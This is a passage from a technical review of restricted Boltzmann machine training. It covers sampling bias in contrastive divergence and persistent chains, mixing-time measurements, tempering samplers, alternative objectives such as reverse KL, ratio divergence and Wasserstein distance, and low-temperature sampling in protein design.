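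Random error in that estimate does little harm on its own. Suppose m = 0.5% and 100 independent chains sample Q correctly. In about 61% of updates, no chain is in A and the bias does not move. In the other 39%, at least one chain is in A, so the push is at least twice as strong as it should be. The average push is still correct, and over 1,000 updates the chains visit A about 500 times.

### Chains that start at the data

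CD-k chains start at training examples and run for a few steps, so they don't give independent samples from Q and reach only states within a few steps of the data. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) calls the result "unnoticed empty modes", meaning low-energy regions that the sampler never visits and that keep a high probability in the finished model.

The two-unit RBM from earlier shows how quickly the push can vanish. Suppose every training example is 00, so the model's second mode, at 11, is spurious. For all the weights below, that mode holds between 40% and 50% of the probability. The hidden unit is on at 11 and off at 00, and the exact gradient for its bias is close to −0.5. A CD-k chain starts at 00 and contributes to the estimate of that gradient only if the hidden unit switches on within k steps.

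| Weight w | Steps between switches | Share of the exact gradient in CD-1 | In CD-10 | In CD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5 | 27% | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 150 | 1.3% | 13% | 74% |
| 20 | 22,000 | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.9% |

At w = 20 the model is as wrong as at w = 10, but ten steps of CD detect less than a thousandth of the error. Weights usually grow during training, so CD gradually becomes less able to correct a distant mode.

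*Thermodynamic Regulation of Finite-Time Gibbs Training in Energy-Based Models* (Süleymanoğlu, 2026) proves a general version of this freezing. If the input to every unit grows without limit while the sampling temperature stays fixed, the fraction of units that change state in a Gibbs step falls to zero. The theorem does not establish that inputs grow large enough to cause freezing in ordinary training runs.

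### Chains that persist

PCD keeps its chains from one update to the next, so a chain has all of training to reach a distant region. The updates also help the chains move. *Representation Learning* (2012) explains that each update slightly raises the energy of the states where the chains are. A spurious mode therefore becomes shallower while a chain is in it, and the chain eventually leaves.

Training with sampled chains works only if the chains visit the modes in the right proportions. In a small example from *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021), CD left a high spurious mode in the middle of the data because its samples never went there. PCD's chains were so strongly correlated that they covered only some of the modes, and the fitted density was still inaccurate.

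Chains that are stuck in their clusters can push a model away from the right proportions. For example, two clusters might each hold half of the data, with a model that has them in the right proportions and 100 chains, 55 of which happen to be in the first cluster. A random split is often off by that much. The estimated gradient on a parameter that raises the first cluster's energy is then 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05, although the exact gradient is zero. At a learning rate of 0.01, if no chain crosses over, 2,000 updates raise the cluster's energy by 1, which cuts its share of the model's probability from 50% to 27%. The rising energy should eventually drive chains out of the cluster, but by then the model has the wrong proportions.

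*Clarifying MCMC-based training of modern EBMs* (2022), which covers energy-based models in general, suggests occasionally resetting persistent chains to the data, because the parameters change too much for the chains to be treated as one long run. Resetting stops the chains from drifting, but it also discards any samples they had reached far from the data.

### One RBM, three ways to start the chains

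Decelle and colleagues tested how much the choice of chains matters. Their main experiments trained RBMs with 500 hidden units on 10,000 black-and-white MNIST digits, using about 200,000 updates with 500 chains each, a learning rate of 0.01 and no weight decay. They compared CD, PCD and a third scheme that starts every chain from random noise at each update, and they varied k from 10 to 10,000. They studied nine datasets, including photographs, clothing, silhouettes and human genetic variants.

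They then asked each trained RBM to generate digits from random noise, with up to 100,000 Gibbs steps. This is a harder test than the usual one, which starts the chains at real images. The results for k = 10 were:

| Where training chains start | Log-likelihood of the data | Samples generated from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples (CD-10) | High | No digits at any length |
| Previous samples (PCD-10) | As high as with up to 10,000 steps per update | Digits, but only after very long sampling, with too many 0s |
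| Random noise | Poor | Digits after 10 steps, later too many 1s |

The model with the poor likelihood produced good digits quickly, while the CD model produced none despite its high likelihood. This is possible because, as calculated earlier, a model that misplaces 99% of its probability loses only 4.61 nats of log-likelihood. The CD model's estimated likelihood may also be too high, because Decelle and colleagues used annealed importance sampling, which underestimates Z if its runs miss the region where the model misplaced probability.

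A chain that starts from noise may fail to reach a digit because it is stuck, so this failure alone does not prove that digits are improbable under Q. A run with CD-100 gives better evidence. Chains started at real digits stayed close to them for about 3,000 steps, then left and settled on images that are not digits. Chains started from noise almost never reached a digit in nearly 200,000 steps. Both sets ended among non-digits, as one would expect if most of the model's probability is there. This is misplaced probability in the strict sense, and it appeared even with 100 sampling steps per update.

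### How they measured sample quality

Decelle and colleagues compared sets of 1,000 generated and 1,000 real images in several ways. Two are simple error measures, one for how pairs of pixels vary together and the other for the images' power spectra, which describe how much coarse and fine detail they contain.

Another measure is how often an image's nearest neighbour comes from the same set, real or generated. If the two sets are indistinguishable, this happens half of the time for both. If the generated images lie in a region of their own, it happens nearly always.

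They also estimated variety by using gzip to compress a mixture of real and generated images, then comparing the file's size with that of compressed real images alone. A larger file means the generated images are less orderly than the data, and a smaller one means they lack diversity.

The last comparison is between the average log-probability the model gives to its own samples and the average it gives to the data. The two should be equal if Q = P. ln Z appears in both averages and cancels, so errors in estimating Z do not affect the difference.

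### Two regimes

Some RBMs were trained with sampling chains that started at random and ran for k steps per update. The quality of their generated samples improved with the number of generation steps up to about k, then got worse. This held whatever the value of k, on all the measures and on the other datasets.

Training compares the data with the chains after k steps and stops changing the model when the two match. It therefore fits the distribution that k steps from noise produce, which equals Q only if k steps are enough to reach equilibrium. If they are not, the RBM has learned a procedure for generating images rather than a probability distribution, and running the procedure for longer makes the images worse. Decelle and colleagues call this the out-of-equilibrium regime. In the equilibrium regime, where k is well above the mixing time, quality improves smoothly with the number of generation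 steps and then stays constant.

One estimate of the mixing time measures how long a chain's state takes to stop resembling its earlier states, and another measures how long chains started from noise and chains started from data take to give the same results. Both estimates exceeded 10 steps after about 1,000 updates, 500 steps after about 10,000, and 10,000 steps after about 100,000. Every fixed number of sampling steps per update (k) that was tried eventually became too small. Training took less than an hour with k = 10 and about two days with k = 10,000.

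Beyond the peak, the generated samples became more probable under the model than the data. For example, an RBM trained with k = 100 from random starts drew all ten digits in fair proportions after 118 generation steps. After almost 200,000 steps, nearly every sample was an upright 1, whether the chain had started from noise or from a real digit. Because a 1 is a valid digit, this model's error was giving the digits the wrong proportions, not placing probability in a region without data. On the clothing images, long sampling gave too many trousers and shoes, and on the genetic data the samples gathered in a small part of the region that the data cover.

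The likelihood objective penalizes such a model. If 99% of the model's probability is on 1s, which make up 10% of the data, its average log-likelihood is about 3.8 nats per image lower than if the shares matched. The exact gradient on a parameter that raises the energy of the 1s would be 0.89, and at a learning rate of 0.01 it would reduce their share to 20% in about 1,300 updates. The model had almost 200,000 updates, so it failed to correct the error because its chains were too short to reach the 1s in the proportions that Q gives them.

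The energies allow a more general test. Decelle and colleagues report that RBMs trained out of equilibrium eventually generate samples with a lower average energy than the data. The energy function is a sum of parameters multiplied by vᵢ, hⱼ or vᵢhⱼ. If we multiply every parameter by a common factor β, the slope of the log-likelihood at β = 1 is therefore

dL/dβ = ⟨E⟩(model) − ⟨E⟩(data)

At a likelihood optimum, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the overall scale of the weights and biases is zero, even if the RBM has too few hidden units and misplaces a lot of probability. When the model's samples have lower average energy than the data, the slope is negative, and shrinking all the weights and biases slightly in proportion would raise the likelihood. The maximum-likelihood objective therefore cannot be the reason for this energy gap.

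### Good pictures from a bad distribution

Short chains from random starts generate images efficiently. With 50 steps per update, Decelle and colleagues obtained digits as good as those from PCD with 1,000 steps, as long as they also stopped generation after about 50 steps. They recommend this method to anyone who only wants samples. It is unsuitable for interpreting the weights, scoring new examples or studying the energies, because these all depend on Q.

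This affects how to interpret the results of Liao and colleagues, whose negative chains also started from noise and ran for 100 steps. *Fast Training and Sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Béreux, Decelle and colleagues, 2024) counts that work among those that exploit out-of-equilibrium effects. The good digits their models generated are therefore evidence that the likelihood gradient with short chains can produce a good generator, but only weak evidence about where the models put their probability.

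### Small models with exact answers

In a small enough RBM, researchers can compare the sampled gradient with the exact one. Sekimoto and Yasuda trained an RBM with 10 visible and 100 hidden units on 100 examples drawn from another RBM. They used 100 persistent chains with one Gibbs step per update and averaged the results over ten runs. As training went on, the error in the estimated averages grew, and the exact log-likelihood of the training data fell.

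Sekimoto and Yasuda also tracked λ₂, the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of Gibbs transition probabilities, and it approached 1 as training began to fail. The relaxation time, which measures how slowly a chain forgets its starting point, is 1/(1 − λ₂). In the two-unit RBM above, the CD-k gradient for the hidden bias is 1 − λ₂ᵏ times the exact gradient. Exact gradient ascent with a small enough learning rate cannot lower the likelihood, so the fall must come from the gradient estimate or the step size. The errors and λ₂ grew at the same time, which points to the estimate.

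Jang and colleagues tested RBMs on magnets, where physics determines how common each kind of configuration should be. In one system, the spins sit on a network of triangles that share corners. Each triangle has two spins pointing in and one out, or the reverse, and the two cases should be equally common. An RBM with 5,000 hidden units, trained with CD on 3,072 spins, gradually became biased toward one case, and using PCD instead removed the bias.

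They attribute the imbalance in the samples to chains that restarted at the data and never sampled the full model distribution. There may be a simpler reason. If every unit takes the values +1 and −1 and all biases are zero, as in their description of this model, flipping every unit leaves the energy unchanged. Such an RBM gives the two cases equal probability whatever its weights, so any imbalance must come from the chains used to sample it.

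### Why fitting better makes sampling harder

The two-unit RBM also shows why sampling gets slower as the fit improves. When the data are two coins that always match, the misplaced probability is the total on 01 and 10, which is about 2·exp(−w/2) for large w. The hidden unit switches about once every exp(w/2) steps. The product of the misplaced probability and this switching time is about 2 for any large w, so halving the misplaced probability doubles the time a Gibbs chain needs to move between 00 and 11.

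A Gibbs chain in this model moves between the two modes mainly through the gap between them. Training should empty that gap, but doing so removes the chain's main route. Longer chains can compensate only for a while, which fits the mixing times Decelle and colleagues measured. The more promising methods let chains move between the modes by another route.

### Samplers that avoid the gap

Parallel tempering, which swaps states between chains at several temperatures, is the standard way around the gap. Béreux and colleagues explain that it struggles with strongly clustered data because modes can vanish abruptly at a particular temperature as the temperature rises. States on either side of that temperature are then too different to swap, so the method needs many closely spaced temperatures.

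During training, by contrast, modes separate gradually. Béreux and colleagues therefore save copies of the RBM at several stages of training and run a chain on each. Copies from neighbouring stages exchange states with a probability that keeps each copy's distribution correct. The earliest copies have hardly any structure, so their chains move freely. A state can travel back to an early copy, move to another mode there and return to the final model.

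Béreux and colleagues tested parallel trajectory tempering on images of 0s and 1s, genetic data and simulated magnets. Ordinary Gibbs chains rarely changed cluster in 10,000 steps, and they estimate that sampling these models properly would take at least one to ten million steps. They counted changes of cluster against the total number of Gibbs steps over all copies, which includes the computation spent on the extra models. Trajectory tempering changed cluster more often than every alternative, and the difference was largest on the genetic data.

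In the same paper, Béreux and colleagues change how training begins. The mixing time rises sharply each time the model splits off a new cluster, and the first splits follow the principal components of the data, the directions in which the data vary most. The researchers find those directions in advance and fit a simplified RBM to at most about four of them. This fit has a single best solution, and they can sample the simplified model without a Markov chain. They then continue with ordinary PCD at 100 steps per update.

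On the four clustered datasets, this start gave a higher likelihood on held-out data than PCD from scratch, and the clusters appeared in the right proportions. Both methods used the likelihood as the objective. On less clustered data, such as small photographs of faces and the full set of MNIST digits, the new start made little difference. Its benefit also fades if training goes on for long, because the persistent chains drift out of equilibrium. Béreux and colleagues suggest combining it with a better sampler throughout training, which they had not yet done.

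Sekimoto and Yasuda used a better sampler throughout. They build on deep tempering, which stacks progressively smaller RBMs, which mix quickly, on top of the one being trained and trains them all together. In the original method, a state moves at most one level up or down per step. In the new one, it can travel to the top of the stack and back in a single step, so it can jump between distant modes in that step.

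Adding three RBMs largely removed the fall in likelihood in the small example. On five clustered datasets with 20 to 65 visible units, the new method's likelihood was at least as high as with Gibbs sampling or deep tempering. Its chains also moved between clusters more often. However, the comparison counts steps, and each step passes through the whole stack, so it does not show how much of the gain would remain for equal computing time. The likelihoods are for the training data, and with 100 hidden units and 100 to 210 examples, a high value can partly reflect memorisation.

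A simpler idea is to adjust the temperature during training, as the driven sampler of Fisher and colleagues does at random. Süleymanoğlu adjusts it according to the chain's activity, measured by how many units change state per step. On MNIST, this gave a much larger effective sample size (the number of independent samples equivalent to the correlated ones) than a fixed temperature did. But chains that run above the model's own temperature sample a flatter distribution than Q, so a larger effective sample size does not guarantee a better estimate of the likelihood gradient.

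### What better sampling leaves

On MNIST, increasing the number of sampling steps per update from 10 to 10,000 produced samples that stayed good over time instead of decaying, for roughly the first 100,000 updates. On clustered data, a better starting point or a better sampler corrected the proportions of the clusters. These changes made large improvements without changing the training objective.

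The measurements are too coarse to show that the repaired models place no probability far from the data. Suppose that a share m of the 1,000 generated images in the nearest-neighbour test lies far from the data and that the rest are perfect. The far images nearly always have a generated image as their nearest neighbour, which raises the overall frequency of generated neighbours from 50% by about m/2. Random variation in the test is about 1.6 percentage points, so the test would probably reveal a misplaced share of 10% but would miss one of 2%. Even if the clusters match in a plot of two principal components, the models could still place some probability in the gaps between them, in directions that the plot does not show.

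Perfect sampling would also not remove errors caused by the model's limited capacity. In Montúfar's example with three pixels and two hidden units, one of the best possible fits puts 25% of its probability on images that never occur, and the exact gradient at that fit is zero.

Training a realistic model without sampling would separate the two causes. *Emergence of Nonequilibrium Latent Cycles in Unsupervised Generative Modeling* comes close to this. Its comparison RBM, which has five hidden units and was trained on 3,000 images of the digits 0, 1 and 2, reached a log-likelihood of about −154 nats. The paper's own model, which has separate weights for the two directions between the layers, reached −145 to −148 nats.

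The RBM's chain tended to stay on one digit, which shows slow mixing but doesn't measure how much probability lies on images that are not digits. The RBM's likelihood also reflects both its size and its training, which used CD-10, while the other model used persistent chains with 40 steps. Five hidden units have only 32 joint states, so the exact negative phase is a sum of 32 terms. Training the same RBM on that exact gradient would show how much of the shortfall comes from CD. Any remaining misplaced probability would then come from the objective and the model's size. One could measure it with independent samples, because one can draw from the 32 hidden states without a Markov chain.

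## What changes when an RBM is trained on a different objective?

Researchers who know the target distribution P can train the same RBM on several objectives and compare the results. In the main experiment of this kind, compared with the forward KL, the reverse KL gave worse samples on six of seven targets, and the sum of the two gave better samples on five. The sampling chains started at the data, so the experiment provides little evidence about the probability far from it. Most alternatives that need only a dataset depend on the model's energies near the data, so they are less sensitive than the likelihood to a distant spurious mode.

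### The reverse KL needs a known target

The reverse KL needs the value of the target distribution P at every state the model generates. *Going deep, reaching further* (2026), a paper on what Boltzmann machines can represent, points out that training normally has access only to samples from P.

Physics and optimisation problems are an exception, because a formula defines P there. Let U(v) be the target's energy, including the temperature factor, so that P(v) = exp(−U(v))/Z_P. Then

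KL(Q||P) = Σᵥ Q(v)[U(v) − F(v)] + ln Z_P − ln Z

The constant Z_P is usually as hard to compute as Z, but it does not depend on the RBM's parameters, so it drops out of the gradient. The gradient for the weight between vᵢ and hⱼ is the covariance, over samples from the model, between vᵢhⱼ and U(v) − F(v). Training therefore lowers the weight if states with both units on tend to be too probable under the model.

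Alcalde Puente and Eremin (2020), in *Convolutional restricted Boltzmann machine aided Monte Carlo*, showed that the same gradient comes from fitting the RBM's free energy F(v) to U(v), up to a constant, by minimising the squared error on samples from the model. They object that an earlier proposal, which fits the energies only on samples from P, leaves the RBM's energies undefined where P is small, so they trained on a mixture of samples from P and from the RBM. Training on the RBM's samples lowers the probability of regions that the RBM favours but that contain no physical states, much as the negative phase does in likelihood training.

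They also trained an RBM without sampling, using the Ising model, a grid of spins that tend to align with their neighbours. A 3-by-3 grid has only 512 states, so they could train on all of them. An RBM with 11 free parameters, whose weights repeat across the grid, can represent this target exactly, so the direction of the KL makes no difference. When they reused the trained weights on much larger grids, the RBM's averages matched those of an ordinary simulation.

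According to *Sampling two-dimensional spin systems with transformers* (2026), neural networks that generate spin configurations are usually trained on the reverse KL. RBMs are not always trained this way. *Data-driven assessment of spectral modes in restricted Boltzmann machines for magnetization reconstruction* (2026) trains with CD-1 on 34,000 simulated Ising configurations, although the energy function is known.

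### Four objectives on the same RBM

Ishida, Ichikawa and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct comparison, in *Ratio Divergence Learning Using Target Energy in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*. They trained RBMs on the forward KL, the reverse KL, the sum of the two, and a new objective that they call the ratio divergence:

RD(P, Q) = Σ P(v′) Q(v) (ln [P(v′)Q(v) / (Q(v′)P(v))])²

The sum runs over all pairs of states, with v′ drawn from P and v from Q. Both partition functions cancel, because each appears once above and once below the line. Multiplying out the square gives

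RD = 2·KL(P||Q)·KL(Q||P) + Σ P(v)(ln [P(v)/Q(v)])² + Σ Q(v)(ln [Q(v)/P(v)])²

The same quantity also equals the square of the summed KLs, plus the variance of ln [P/Q] over the data and the variance of ln [Q/P] over the model's samples. A model therefore scores badly if it drops a cluster or generates states that are very improbable under P.

Ishida and colleagues wanted RBMs that propose moves for a simulation of P that accepts or rejects each one. They proved that the average acceptance rate is at least exp(−√RD), where RD is the ratio divergence. The rate is therefore at least 73% when RD is 0.1 and at least 37% when RD is 1.

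They used four kinds of target:

- an Ising model on a 12-by-12 grid, cold enough to have two clusters of states
- the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, in which 144 spins all interact with random strengths
- the maximum independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of nodes in a network with no two connected, on networks of 250 nodes
- the maximum cut problem, which asks for the split of a network that cuts the most connection weight, on four benchmark networks of 800 nodes

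For each target they drew 16,384 training examples and 1,024 validation examples from a long parallel tempering simulation. Every RBM had as many hidden units as visible ones and trained for up to 1,000 epochs. They repeated training and sampling with five random seeds.

After training, they ran 16,384 chains for 100 Gibbs steps and compared the target energies of the resulting states with those of the training data. The table gives the distance between the two energy distributions (lower is better). The energy scales differ between targets, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

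| Target (number of units) | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Sum of both | Ratio divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ising (144) | 8.9 | 9.8 | 2.4 | **1.6** |
| Sherrington–Kirkpatrick (144) | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 | **0.5** |
| Independent set (250) | **2.0** | 57.0 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Maximum cut, G1 (800) | 34.6 | 85.9 | **22.7** | 619.1 |
| Maximum cut, G6 (800) | 13.3 | 182.9 | **5.7** | 124.6 |
| Maximum cut, G14 (800) | **20.5** | 67.0 | 31.7 | 66.0 |
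| Maximum cut, G18 (800) | 17.8 | 92.5 | **5.9** | 9.1 |

The ratio divergence was best only on the two smallest targets. The reverse KL was clearly worse than the forward KL on the five larger targets, and the two were within error bars of each other on the Ising model. If the likelihood objective were the main reason for poor samples, we would expect the reverse KL to do better.

Ishida and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the ratio divergence is superior, and that its advantage grows with the size of the target. This conclusion rests largely on a different measure, the energy error, which is the mean squared difference between the RBM's energy gap and the true one over pairs of validation examples. The ratio divergence had a lower energy error than the forward KL on every target, and its error grew more slowly with size on the Ising and Sherrington–Kirkpatrick models.

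The energy error favors RBMs trained on the ratio divergence, because it equals twice the variance of ln [P/Q] over the data, which is one of the terms of that divergence. It also depends only on the model's energies for states drawn from P. On the network G1, the RBM trained on the ratio divergence had the lowest energy error of the four and by far the worst samples. Its energies were accurate among good cuts, but its chains left those cuts for states with very different energies.

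They also measured diversity, by plotting samples along the data's two main directions of variation and by counting how many units differ between pairs of samples. On the independent set problem, RBMs trained on either KL divergence alone generated samples in only part of the region that the data occupy. RBMs trained on the sum of the two KL divergences, or on the ratio divergence, generated samples across the whole region.

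This is surprising for the forward KL, because its optimum should include every cluster. The energy error on this target also fell at first and then rose for both the forward and reverse KL. Ishida and colleagues interpret the rise as overfitting, but the reverse KL uses no training data to overfit. Collapse onto a few clusters could explain the rise for the reverse KL. Gibbs chains that did not keep up with the model as it changed could explain both rises, since every objective in the comparison relies on samples from the RBM.

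### What the comparison leaves open

All 16,384 chains started at training examples, so the test could detect a distant spurious mode only if chains reached it within 100 steps. In the two-unit RBM at w = 20, with data consisting only of 00, the model misplaces half of its probability on 11. Fewer than one in 200 chains started at 00 would be at 11 after 100 steps, so the samples would look almost perfect. A model that gave a cluster far too little probability could also appear to cover it, because chains started in that cluster could still be there after 100 steps.

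The forward KL uses only examples from the target, while the other three objectives use the target's exact energy at every state they evaluate. An improvement over the forward KL could come from this extra information rather than from the direction of the divergence. To separate the two effects, one could train on the forward KL using the energies too, for example by weighting the model's samples by P/Q.

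It is also unclear whether the RBMs were large enough. The exact Ising construction of Alcalde Puente and Eremin uses two hidden units per spin, which would be 288 on the 12-by-12 grid, and Ishida and colleagues used 144. A different construction might need fewer than 288.

If the model is too small, combining the divergences does not keep probability out of the gaps, as the single Gaussian fitted to two clusters 10 apart shows. The table gives the best fit for each objective and the share of its samples that lie more than three cluster standard deviations from both clusters.

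| Objective | Centre of the best fit | Standard deviation | Share of samples far from both clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Midpoint | 5.1 | 42% |
| Sum of both KLs | Midpoint | 4.3 | 42% |
| Ratio divergence | Midpoint | 3.9 | 43% |
| Reverse KL | One cluster | 1.0 | 0.3% |

Training on the sum or the ratio divergence narrows the curve, which moves samples from the outer edges into the gap. Only the reverse KL empties the gap, and it does so by fitting just half of the data.

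Ciarella, Trinquier and colleagues (2022), in *Machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo fails at sampling computationally hard problems*, chose a target based on colouring random networks, which is exponentially hard for ordinary simulations to sample. Every machine-learning method they tried failed on it. According to Ishida and colleagues' summary, models trained on the forward KL covered many peaks but missed their detailed structure, while models trained on the reverse KL collapsed onto a few peaks.

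### Penalising distance from the data

The forward KL depends on how much probability is misplaced and not on where it goes. Montavon, Müller and Cuturi (2016), in *Wasserstein Training of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, used an objective that does depend on the location. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For binary images, they measured distance by the number of pixels that differ:

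W = min over π of [Σ π(v, v′) D(v, v′) − τ·H(π)]

Here π is a plan that assigns the model's probability to data points, D is the distance, and H(π) is the plan's entropy. The entropy term, with strength τ, smooths the problem and makes it much faster to solve.

The earlier model with four pixels and separate halves generates 1111 and 0000 half the time, although the data contain only 1100 and 0011. Its Wasserstein distance from the data, without smoothing, is one pixel, because half of the probability must move two pixels. If that half were on images one pixel away from the data, the distance would be half a pixel. The forward KL is ln 2 in both cases, as long as the two data patterns share the remaining probability equally.

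The gradient of the Wasserstein distance assigns each model sample a value, which is higher for samples whose probability must move farther to match the data, and lowers the probability of samples with high values. It can only reweight samples that the model already generates, so it gives no useful direction when all of them are far from the data. Montavon and colleagues therefore added the forward KL and weight decay to the objective and started from an RBM already trained by maximum likelihood. Training without this initialization led to degenerate solutions.

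"Wasserstein Training of Restricted Boltzmann Machines" compares standard and Wasserstein-trained RBMs with 400 hidden units on three small datasets: shrunken images of the digit 0, lists of the US states and Canadian provinces where plant species grow, and 128-bit codes for handwritten digits. The Wasserstein RBM generated round zeros with less noise than the standard RBM's, but they were less varied than the data. Plotted along the data's two main directions, the standard RBM's samples covered the data evenly, while the Wasserstein RBM's samples formed small dense clusters and left out other regions.

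The RBM that produces cleaner samples loses some likelihood. *Wasserstein Training of Boltzmann Machines*, a 2015 preprint by the same researchers, reports a low KL for the standard RBM and plots how the KL varied with the training settings, but gives no values in nats. A test on Gaussians allows an estimate of how much likelihood is lost. The researchers compared 100 samples from a ten-dimensional Gaussian with 100 from a scaled copy of it, and the best-scoring copy was always narrower than the original, even without smoothing.

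In the reviews that NIPS published with the paper (2016), one reviewer read the best scale off the plot as about 0.65, whereas maximum likelihood gave between 0.95 and 1.05 in the reviewer's own trials. A Gaussian shrunk to 0.65 in ten dimensions has a forward KL of 2.5 nats, more than the penalty for a model that misplaces 90% of its probability.

The shrinkage comes from having too few samples. A hundred points in ten dimensions are far apart, and model samples near the centre are closer, on average, to the data points than samples that spread as widely as the data. The reviewer also quotes an error that falls as n^(−1/11), so ten thousand times as many samples would reduce it only by a factor of 2.3.

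Two reviewers suspected that the entropy smoothing, not the Wasserstein distance, caused the clustering. One proposed comparing the model with an RBM trained on the KL divergence plus an entropy penalty. The published paper does not include this comparison, but it shows that more smoothing produces tighter clusters.

Montavon and colleagues also tested whether the models could restore missing pixels, arguing that probability far from the data would hurt the standard RBM on this task. The Wasserstein RBM did as well or better. But the task hides only nine pixels of a real image, so all 512 possible completions lie within nine pixels of the original, and a spurious mode elsewhere has no effect on the result.

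### Objectives that need only a dataset

Most other objectives for energy-based models avoid the partition function and also need only samples. Dai and Du (2026) show in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that many of them have a gradient with the same two phases as the likelihood's. The methods differ mainly in where they get the negative-phase samples, and the gradient differs from the likelihood's if those samples don't follow the model's own distribution.

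Pseudolikelihood is a popular alternative for binary data. It trains the model to predict each unit from all the others, which is equivalent to drawing negative samples by changing at most one unit of a training example. For the two-unit RBM at w = 20, with data consisting only of 00, the log-likelihood is −0.69 nats because the model puts half of its probability on 11. The log-pseudolikelihood is −0.0002 nats, almost the maximum of zero, because 11 is two changes away from the data and is left out of the calculation. Training on pseudolikelihood instead of likelihood would therefore barely penalize this error.

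Score matching, which fits the slope of the log-probability at the data, has a similar limitation. Dai and Du show that score matching is equivalent to taking one very small sampling step from each data point, so it never reaches spurious regions far from the data. It also requires continuous data. *Computationally efficient goodness-of-fit tests through kernelized Stein discrepancy* (2025) applies score matching to an RBM with 30 continuous visible units and 6 hidden units, but fits only six scale parameters.

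Score matching can also get the relative sizes of separate clusters wrong, a problem known as mode blindness. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) adds a classification objective to address this and proves that its optimum is the true distribution. Like most recent work of this kind, it concerns neural networks on continuous data, not binary RBMs.

Noise-contrastive estimation trains the model to distinguish data from noise with a known distribution. Noise samples can in principle land in any region, but *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) warns that the method can fail when the noise and the data do not overlap. For 784-pixel images, uniformly random noise would almost never land in a small spurious mode.

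Adversarial training replaces the Gibbs chains with a generator, a second network that learns to sample from the current model. (The critic of Fisher and colleagues instead scores the RBM's own samples.) The generator minimizes the reverse KL divergence to the model, so it tends to miss some of the model's modes. In *Exploring bidirectional bounds for minimax-training of Energy-based models*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) fixed the energy function at the correct one for a toy dataset, trained only the generator, and saw it collapse onto some of the modes.

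Training an RBM with a generator can leave misplaced probability in regions the generator misses. The energy function's objective is then the negative log-likelihood minus the reverse KL from the generator to the model. If the generator matches the model everywhere except in a region A that it never samples, that KL is −ln(1 − m), where m is the model's probability in A. This equals the likelihood's penalty for misplacing m, so the two cancel, and the objective doesn't penalize the model's probability in A.

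Because this bound is loose, Geng and colleagues instead trained the energy function on an upper bound of the negative log-likelihood, which stopped the training loss from diverging. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) keeps the likelihood gradient and adds a loss that encourages its short sampling chains to produce varied, low-energy images. The paper's reason is that the gradient is most biased when the sampler fails to reach the model's low-energy regions.

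## Why do users of trained RBMs sample at a lower temperature?

Samples from a trained RBM often include too many improbable states, and lowering the sampling temperature shifts probability towards the states to which the model already assigns the most. In protein and RNA design, this makes sequences more likely to work but reduces their variety. Weight decay is the best-supported explanation for why the trained distribution is too spread out. Scarce data and a slow training sampler tend to make it too concentrated instead.

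### Two ways to cool an RBM

The sampling temperature T divides the energy when the model generates samples, while training uses T = 1. With β = 1/T, the cooled model is

Q_β(v, h) = exp(−βE(v, h)) / Z_β

Every term of the energy contains one bias or one weight, so cooling is the same as multiplying every bias and weight by β. The cooled model is therefore an ordinary RBM with the same units, and Gibbs sampling works as before.

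Raising the visible distribution Q(v) to a power is a different operation. Let x = cⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢWᵢⱼ be the input to hidden unit j, which contributes the factor 1 + exp(x) to Q(v). Doubling all parameters turns this factor into 1 + exp(2x), but squaring Q(v) turns it into

(1 + exp(x))² = 1 + 2·exp(x) + exp(2x)

The squared factor is 1 + 1/cosh(x) times as large. This ratio is 2 when x = 0 and close to 1 when x is far from zero, so squaring leaves more probability than halving the temperature does on states where hidden units have inputs near zero. In the two-unit RBM at w = 4, the hidden unit's input is zero at 01 and 10, which never occur if the data are two matched coins. The model gives these states 21% of its probability at T = 1. Halving the temperature reduces this to 3.5%, and squaring Q(v) reduces it to 6.6%.

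Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2018), in *Learning protein constitutive motifs from sequence data*, sample from the exact square by building a larger RBM. They double the visible biases and give every hidden unit a twin with the same bias and weights. Each hidden factor then appears twice:

Q₂(v) ∝ exp(2·Σᵢ bᵢvᵢ) · Πⱼ [1 + exp(cⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢWᵢⱼ)]² ∝ Q(v)²

Their derivation writes conditional probabilities where it needs joint ones, but the result is correct. Their hidden units take real values instead of 0 and 1, which doesn't affect the argument. Using three copies of each hidden unit and tripling the visible biases would give the cube of the distribution, up to normalization. Duplicating only some of the hidden units gives extra weight to the features they represent. Duplicating all of them gives only whole-number powers, while scaling the energy allows any temperature.

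### Designed proteins and RNA

Tubiana and colleagues trained RBMs with 100 hidden units on two families of short protein domains, one with 8,062 natural sequences and one with 7,503. Sequences generated by the duplicated RBMs had a higher probability under the original model than natural sequences did. This is weak evidence of their quality, because duplication squares the model's distribution, which always raises the average log-probability of its samples.

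A better test used a simulated protein of 27 amino acids that folds on a 3-by-3-by-3 grid, where one can compute the exact probability that a sequence folds into a chosen shape. All the training sequences had a folding probability above 99%. Ordinary designs folded about as well as the training sequences, and designs from the duplicated RBM folded better than both. So squaring not only removed misplaced probability but also moved the samples towards the best-folding part of P.

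Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues (2026), in *Spherical Boltzmann machines*, cite two laboratory studies in which sampling at a lower temperature (β > 1) improved the function of designed sequences. William Russ and others designed versions of the enzyme chorismate mutase in 2020 with a related Boltzmann model, and Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues designed the RNA switches described earlier. Tulinski and colleagues note that the improved sequences are often less varied, citing 2026 work by Francesco Calvanese and others on steering protein models. They also cite a 2025 paper by Peter Fields and others on temperature tuning, and consider the trade-off between function and variety poorly understood.

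Lowering the temperature can quickly reduce variety. Suppose two clusters each hold half of Q, spread evenly over their states, and one has ten times as many states as the other. Squaring Q reduces the wider cluster's share from 50% to 9%, and raising Q to the fourth power reduces it to 0.1%. A protein subfamily with very diverse members could therefore almost vanish from the designs, even though the trained model gave it the right share.

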